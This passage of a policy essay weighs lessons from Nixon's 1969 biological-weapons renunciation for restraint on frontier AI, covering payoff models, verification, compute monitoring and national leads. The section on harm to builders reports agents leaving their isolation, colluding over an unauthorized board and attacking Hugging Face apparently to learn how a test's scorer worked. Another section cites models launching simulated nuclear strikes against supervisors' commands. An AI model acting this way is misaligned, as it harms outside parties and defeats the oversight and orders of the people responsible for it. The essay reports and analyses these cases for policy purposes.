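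Congress could reduce this risk by having the cap expire on a set date unless China matched it or new evidence of danger justified an extension. That would make the cap easier to reverse and so less convincing to Beijing. A government that doesn't expect the other side to reciprocate should accept this trade-off, because its first concern is to limit its own losses. The moratorium eventually helped revive negotiations on nuclear testing, but the United States might not have time to wait for a similar result.

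American officials could at least use the new dialogue to explain a cap to their Chinese counterparts before announcing it. Washington apparently did not explain its renunciation to the Soviets before announcing it in 1969.

### A ban on one use or line of research

A narrow ban is closest to what Nixon did, since he gave up one kind of weapon and kept the rest of the arsenal. Such a ban is attractive when the banned activity is worth little to the country giving it up but would be dangerous if others pursued it.

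A rule that humans must take part in military decisions comes close to this. Commanders generally want to control their own weapons, so they would lose little by following the rule as long as human judgment remained fast enough. If Bessent's account is accurate, Trump and Xi have already agreed on it. Verifying compliance would be very difficult, because an army could remove the human from a weapon system by changing its software, and nobody outside would notice until a war. The agreement could still influence how both armies train and what equipment they buy.

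A ban on fully automated AI research is much harder for one country to adopt alone. Amodei calls such research "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company, but it could be worth more than any other use of AI because it would speed up all the others. Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so an inspector would have to judge how much human supervision was enough. Biological weapons inspectors face a similar problem in deciding whether a laboratory's work is defensive.

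Bans do better when a violation is easy to see. In 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, because such tests scatter debris in orbit. Any country with good radar can detect a broken satellite. Sarah Erickson writes in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study that the UN General Assembly took up the idea that same year and that 54 companies in 17 countries endorsed it. By 2025 Italy had proposed considering a legally binding version. Few AI bans would be as easy to check, though a ban on releasing a certain kind of model to the public would come close.

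### The payoff model with numbers for AI

In the model used for the Soviet case, restraint is worthwhile when c − v > D × d, where v is the technology's value to the country, c is its total downside, d is the harm if a rival builds it, and D is how much restraint changes the probability that a rival builds it. For AI, "building" can mean training the next generation of frontier models.

Suppose v = 30, c = 25 and d = 40. These numbers are also invented, but here the technology is worth more than it costs. Then (c − v)/d = −5/40 = −0.125, so the country gains from restraint only if it makes the rival more than 12.5 percentage points less likely to build. If the rival was 90 percent likely to build, restraint would have to lower that to 77.5 percent for the country to break even. If the rival didn't respond at all, the country that held back would be worse off by 5.

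The claim that Moscow would have expanded its program anyway supports Nixon's decision. But when v is greater than c, the claim that China will build AI regardless of what the United States does is a good reason not to hold back. Restraint is then worthwhile only if the rival responds to it.

In ChinaTalk's argument about copying, the response doesn't depend on Chinese goodwill. If Chinese companies could not build the next generation of models without an American one to follow, D would be negative even if Beijing wanted to race. If they were only delayed, D would be closer to zero, or zero over a longer period.

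The result also depends heavily on whether c includes the risk of losing control of the system. Suppose losing control would do 1,000 units of harm, 25 times as much as the rival's success. Each percentage point of that risk then adds 10 to c.

| Chance of losing control | c | Restraint pays if the rival becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | at least 12.5 points less likely to build |
| 0.5 percent | 30 | no more likely to build |
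| 1 percent | 35 | at most 12.5 points more likely to build |
| 2 percent | 45 | at most 37.5 points more likely to build |

A risk of 1 percent is enough to justify slowing down without reciprocation, with a margin of safety. Much of the disagreement over whether to slow down may come from different estimates of this risk, which nobody knows how to measure.

The table overstates the case for restraint, because the rival could also lose control of its system, and the harm might cross borders. If the rival's risk is also 1 percent, d rises from 40 to 50 and the margin shrinks from 12.5 points to 10. If the rival is careless and its risk is 5 percent, d rises to 90 and the margin is under 6 points. Restraint is still the better choice in both cases, but the United States would have to be more confident that its restraint was not encouraging China to build.

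The model also adds the two countries' risks together, which is wrong for a disaster that could happen only once. If each country had a 50 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, the combined risk would be 75 percent, not 100. If one country stopped, the risk would fall by only 25 points, so at such high levels of risk, one country stopping alone achieves much less than both stopping together.

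A pause of weeks is easier to justify, because the company or country gives up only a little of v. If it gives up 2 of the 30 units and the extra safety work lowers the chance of losing control from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, the expected loss from losing control falls by 3 units, so the pause is worthwhile even if the rival does not respond.

### Months of lead and years of hidden cheating

Estimates of the American lead are fairly close together. ChinaTalk says six to seven months, 80,000 Hours six and a half, and Sacks six to nine. Amodei says the best American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. These figures compare models' test results, so they could be wrong if companies on either side have much better unreleased models.

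Western governments went 210 months after the signing of the BWC without solid confirmation of Soviet cheating, going by Leitenberg's date for Pasechnik's defection. That is more than 30 times a lead of six and a half months and more than 17 times a lead of a year. A secret AI program that went undetected for even a twentieth of that time could use up the whole lead.

A country that joins an agreement to slow down therefore needs a lead longer than the time it would take to discover cheating, decide that the evidence is good enough and restart its own work. Suppose the cheater gains a month on its rival for every month it cheats. If discovery takes three months, and the decision and the restart take one month each, a lead of six and a half months shrinks to one and a half. The decision might well take longer, since American agencies argued about Sverdlovsk for more than ten years.

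The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect. The Soviet program could stay hidden partly because nobody used its products. A country that trained a superior model in secret would probably want to use it, and rivals might notice the results in cyberattacks, weapons or scientific work. But if the country used the model only to speed up its own research, rivals might notice little until it was well ahead.

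### What monitoring could and could not reveal

Frontier AI is easier to monitor than biology in one important way, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, and few companies can make the best ones. Governments could use production figures and sales records to estimate how much computing power a country has, much as UN inspectors used Iraq's import records to expose Al Hakam. The estimate would miss smuggled chips and be less reliable for a country that made its own.

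A country would also find it hard to hide a very large AI data center. A large data center needs as much electricity as a city, along with heavy cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines. Construction usually takes many months, which would give other governments some warning.

An existing data center is a harder problem because the same chips can train a new model or answer questions from customers, and operators can switch between the two in days. The building would look much the same from outside either way. A country could therefore obey a cap on training and still be able to break it within a week. The Soviet reserve factories posed a similar danger, but they would have needed up to a year to reach full production.

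Monitoring hardware would also miss progress that requires little of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek is known for getting more out of fewer chips, and distillation lets a company improve a model without repeating all the work behind the original. A cap on computing power would weaken as methods improved, unless governments kept lowering it. Satellites could not show what a model was for, whether it was doing research unsupervised, or whether someone had stolen it.

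Inspectors inside the buildings could learn more. Wasil and colleagues describe how, under the first START treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Russian inspectors permanently monitored certain factories and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors at data centers could count chips in the same way. To find out what the chips were doing, they would need records of the computing jobs, which contain some of the companies' most valuable secrets. The United States refused biological inspections in 2001 partly to protect company secrets.

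Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. The evaluators could confirm to the American government that a company was obeying a cap. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe evaluators whom Americans had chosen, just as Soviet officers doubted what they heard about Fort Detrick. An international agreement would have to let each country see some of the evidence for itself.

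Even good inspectors often need someone to tell them where to look. Wasil and colleagues note that an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that international inspectors then confirmed Iran had broken its obligations. For AI, chip records, satellite images and protected whistleblowers could together plausibly uncover a large secret training program within months. They would be much less likely to uncover a small team with a better method and a few thousand chips.

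## Where the comparison with commercial AI fails

The Army's biological weapons program was a small item in the defense budget, while frontier AI is a huge industry, which makes it much harder for a government to hold back. Other differences favor restraint. Large AI projects are harder to hide than germ laboratories, and a badly controlled system can hurt the company that built it.

### Money and defenders

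In 1969, Nixon's advisers discussed *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a study by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group. It put the cost of the whole biological program at $36.4 million a year, a little over $300 million in today's money. The Army had no missiles ready to deliver biological agents and only eight aircraft spray tanks.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). At that rate, the four companies spend the annual budget of the Army's biological program, adjusted for inflation, in about four hours. AI also brings in money. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports revenue that would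 cover the Army program's annual budget in less than two days. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

Nobody outside the armed forces bought biological weapons, and the National Security Council staff knew of no country that considered them important to its security. A Defense Department position paper, printed in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1970* (1969), warned that giving up chemical and biological weapons unilaterally would weaken deterrence. But by November only the Joint Chiefs still wanted to keep the biological weapons.

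Private companies had a small stake. The same paper shows that about $26 million of the $90 million research budget for chemical and biological warfare went to contractors, mostly in industry. Nixon also did not end all the biological work. The government budgeted $17.5 million for it in fiscal year 1971, nearly half the whole program's previous cost, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970).

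The chemical weapons that Nixon kept had more support in the government than the biological weapons he gave up, so in this respect they are closer to AI. The government planned to spend $172 million on chemical warfare in fiscal year 1970, including tear gas and herbicides, and held about 30,000 tons of mustard and nerve agents. Frontier AI has far more money and many more defenders than chemical weapons ever had.

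The spending figures do overstate what a slowdown would cost. Investors are paying for what they hope AI will earn, and many customers have yet to see results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), only 37 percent of firms reported any effect on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Existing models would also stay on sale during a slowdown. Nixon gave up biological weapons altogether, but a country that delays the next generation of AI loses only the benefits it would have had during the delay.

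That difference could still be worth billions of dollars to a company whose customers switch to whichever model is best. Its investors, its employees and many of its users would have good reason to fight a slowdown in Congress, whereas the Joint Chiefs had no such allies in 1969.

### Who gives the order

Nixon ended the offensive program with a memorandum. The government owned the weapons, the production plant and the main laboratories, and the people who ran them worked for the Defense Department. Officers could argue against the order, but they could not take the program to another employer.

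No American president has that kind of control over frontier AI. In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A president would probably need a new law to impose a binding limit on training.

In 2023 Kissinger, who ran the 1969 review, and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that governments had led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies were driving AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) repeat the point in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and add that companies competing for first place may give too little weight to national interests.

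A private company can pause without waiting for any government, as Anthropic did in November. But a company that pauses alone may lose customers to its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. A law that bound every American developer would solve both problems, though it would not cover foreign developers.

The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the US government does, so it might find it easier to order a halt or to keep an agreement between the two countries to slow down. On balance, private control makes restraint harder for the United States.

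### One model, many uses

Nixon could give up anthrax bombs and keep vaccine research because the bombs had only one use, whereas fermenters and microbiologists have many. A frontier model can use the same weights to help a chemist look for a drug, write accounting software and plan a cyberattack, so no government can remove the military uses by closing a building or burning a stockpile. Slowing the model's development would also slow the medical research it could help with.

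Governments have handled dual-use technologies before. The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes nuclear power while checking that its members do not build nuclear weapons, and the organization that enforces the chemical weapons ban supports peaceful chemistry. Members of both accept inspections and get support for peaceful uses in return. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could attract members in the same way, by sharing safe applications.

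Nuclear inspectors can look for a physical step that separates most peaceful work from weapons work, such as enriching uranium far beyond what an ordinary power plant needs. AI has no obvious equivalent. A government that wants to regulate frontier models has to limit either their size, which affects every use, or how people use them, which is hard to check.

A company that builds a model can sell it while withholding some of its capabilities, an option the Army lacked. When OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such restrictions cost a company only some of its revenue, and they work until someone steals the model or finds a way around them. AI's generality makes it harder to slow as a whole, but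 leaves room to restrict particular uses.

### The missing substitute

Nixon's advisers could do without biological weapons because the United States had nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons would still help to deter an open attack by a country with better AI, but they are no substitute for AI in writing software, speeding up research or protecting a power company from hackers. A country that fell behind in AI would have to go without these benefits or buy what it needed from the leader.

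Fujimoto and Benz describe a substitute, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, and states that expected this would be less likely to try. A country that trusted this threat to work could slow its own work with less fear of what a rival might build.

The proposal is much less dependable than the deterrent Nixon relied on. The United States had its missiles and bombers ready in 1969, but no government has shown that it could stop a rival's AI project, let alone without starting a war. A government would also have to discover the project in time to sabotage it. Even a reliable threat would address only the military danger. It would not replace the income and scientific work that a country gave up, which is one of the clearest reasons restraint is harder with AI.

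### Competition without cheating

No treaty bans frontier AI, so a Chinese company that trains a stronger model while American companies wait is competing openly rather than secretly breaking an agreement.

Unlike Biopreparat, such a company can recruit in public and spend the income from its models on building better ones. It also faces no long-standing taboo. By 1969 the ban on using germs in war was 44 years old, and even governments that kept biological weapons preferred not to defend having them. A government that denounced a rival merely for building better AI would find few supporters.

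Open competition does let the country that slows down learn much sooner what its rival is doing. A year after Nixon's announcement, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group still described useful intelligence on Soviet production and stocks of biological weapons as "nonexistent". By contrast, American researchers can test a Chinese model soon after its release. The government could review its slowdown every few months and drop it if the gap was closing too fast, although it would know less about models that Chinese companies had not released.

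Under a treaty, a rival that kept building AI would have to hide the work, which would make it slower and more expensive, but other countries would also take longer to find out. The lack of a treaty therefore poses a different problem, but not clearly a worse one.

### Whether a lead compounds

AI companies use their current models to help build new ones, whereas the Army's scientists could not use one pathogen to design the next. An AI company that is ahead may therefore also be able to move faster. Many opponents of a slowdown fear that, as a result, even a short pause would set back those who paused by much longer than the pause itself.

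They would be right if, for example, each model sped up work on the next, so that capability took 12 months to double, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, and a follower moved along the same path six months behind.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 times |

The lead is six months in every row, but acceleration makes each month of it worth much more. If the leader paused for three months, it would lose three months of lead whether it paused early or late. The lead would grow only if the leader had something that the follower will not have when it reaches the same stage, such as more chips bought with higher revenue. Copying shortens the lead.

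There is some evidence from 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

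Other results are less impressive. The OpenAI system needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), set AI agents to work on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI were speeding up research dramatically, we would expect the index to rise faster each year, unless progress is also getting harder.

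AI is probably speeding up parts of AI research, but nobody has shown that it is lengthening the leaders' advantage in months. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were still only six or seven months behind. Compounding is therefore a weak objection to a pause of a few weeks, but a serious one to a cap lasting a year or more. Research might become largely automated in that time, and a country that had used up its lead could fall behind when each month mattered most.

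### Chips, power and people

Biological weapons were easy to hide. The officials who reviewed the American program in 1970 noted that a country could, at modest cost, adapt an existing drug or chemical factory and deliver the agents with fairly simple weapons. A small quantity of agent could also do great damage. The 1969 study describes target areas of hundreds of square miles.

Large AI training runs are much more conspicuous than the production of biological agents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. By contrast, the Army's pilot plant for biological agents cost only $5.5 million a year to run.

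Much of this advantage disappears once training is over. A thief can copy a finished model's weights onto ordinary storage drives and run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. The weights resemble a seed culture, from which a laboratory can grow a new stock. According to Fujimoto and Benz, Kissinger and Allison also noted that advances in AI come from small laboratories as well as computing clusters.

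American AI workers are also freer to speak than Soviet weapons scientists were. Pasechnik had to leave his country to describe what his institute did. In October 2026, people who had recently left AI companies testified about the risks of AI at a public hearing of the New York City Council, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council as local governments take up safety...* (2026).

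Chinese researchers would probably take a much greater risk than American researchers would if they exposed a project their government wanted to hide. Outspoken employees therefore help Beijing check on American companies more than they help Washington check on Chinese ones. This could still be useful to the United States, because Chinese officials would have less reason to doubt an American slowdown if engineers could complain publicly about any company that was secretly continuing its work.

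### When an unsafe system harms its builder

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a test of how well OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack into computers. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

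The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until July 20, about a week after it ended.

The incident only partly supports the idea that an unsafe system harms its builder first, since the agents broke into another company's computers. It also hurt OpenAI, which paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company soon faced a Senate investigation as well. But investors do not seem to have been scared away. By the end of September, OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters cited.

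A worse failure could do more damage to the company that built the system. An AI agent that escapes human control usually starts on its developer's own computers, close to the company's code and most valuable models. A company that understands this has a selfish reason to be careful, even if it cares little about anyone else's safety.

Makers of germ weapons had a similar reason for restraint, but it did not stop the Soviet Union. Donald MacArthur, a Pentagon research official, told the House Committee on Appropriations in June 1969 that the United States did not try to develop contagious agents as weapons because they might "boomerang" on its own people. The Soviet government faced much the same danger, but its scientists turned smallpox and plague into weapons, and the program continued for more than a decade after the deaths at Sverdlovsk.

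Soviet leaders could tolerate the danger because other people died in the accidents and the KGB could hide the evidence. AI companies can lose customers or be sued, and Hugging Face was free to publish what had happened to it. A secret government project would face much less of this pressure.

The most extreme AI accident, in which a system escaped control, might threaten the leaders themselves, unlike a leak of anthrax. That ought to deter them more strongly, but only if they believed it could happen. Even then, they might go ahead if they thought a rival was about to build the same system with less care. The risk of harm to the builder makes restraint somewhat easier, but it would be unwise to rely on that risk.

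### The differences side by side

| Difference from the 1969 case | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|
| AI has revenue, investors and users | Much harder |
| Private companies make most of the decisions | Harder, though a company can pause on its own |
| One model has civilian and military uses | Harder for a general slowdown; particular uses can still be restricted |
| Nothing replaces AI as nuclear weapons replaced germs | Harder |
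| A rival that continues breaks no treaty | Different: the rival has no need to hide, so others learn sooner |
| A lead may become more valuable as AI speeds up research | Harder for long pauses, with mixed evidence so far |
| Large training runs need many chips and much power | Easier, until someone copies the finished model |
| Employees can speak out | Easier, mainly in open societies |
| An unsafe system may harm its builder | Slightly easier |

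### Military programs closer to the 1969 case

Some military uses of AI avoid most of these difficulties. The closest parallel to Nixon's decision would be a promise never to let an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. A president could forbid it with an order, and no company would lose an important market. Human officers already do the job. Automating it would bring little military benefit, perhaps saving a few minutes in a crisis, and a mistake could destroy the country that built the system.

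Experiments also raise doubts about whether current models would be reliable. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues put 12 AI models in simulated crises and found that models could launch nuclear strikes against their supervisors' commands. A commander would have little use for a weapon that might ignore an order to hold fire, though newer models may behave differently.

Such a promise would have to be narrow. The Pentagon has been developing Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a system that uses AI to sort information from many sensors so that commanders can decide faster. One of its aims is to connect nuclear command and communications to the rest of the network. The armed forces value this work highly, so they would resist a ban on all AI near nuclear weapons much more than a ban on letting AI order a launch.

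A military program that used AI to design pathogens would be even closer in purpose to the old Army program. But there is nothing left to renounce, because Article I of the BWC already bans developing biological weapons, whatever tools the scientists use.

Weapons that choose and kill people without human approval are a weaker match. Meselson's argument about cheap weapons applies to them, since small states and armed groups may be able to afford autonomous drones long before a modern air force. But armies have a use for such drones when an enemy jams the radio link to the operator, and defense companies are eager to sell them. Generals would probably defend them as firmly as they defended chemical weapons in 1969.
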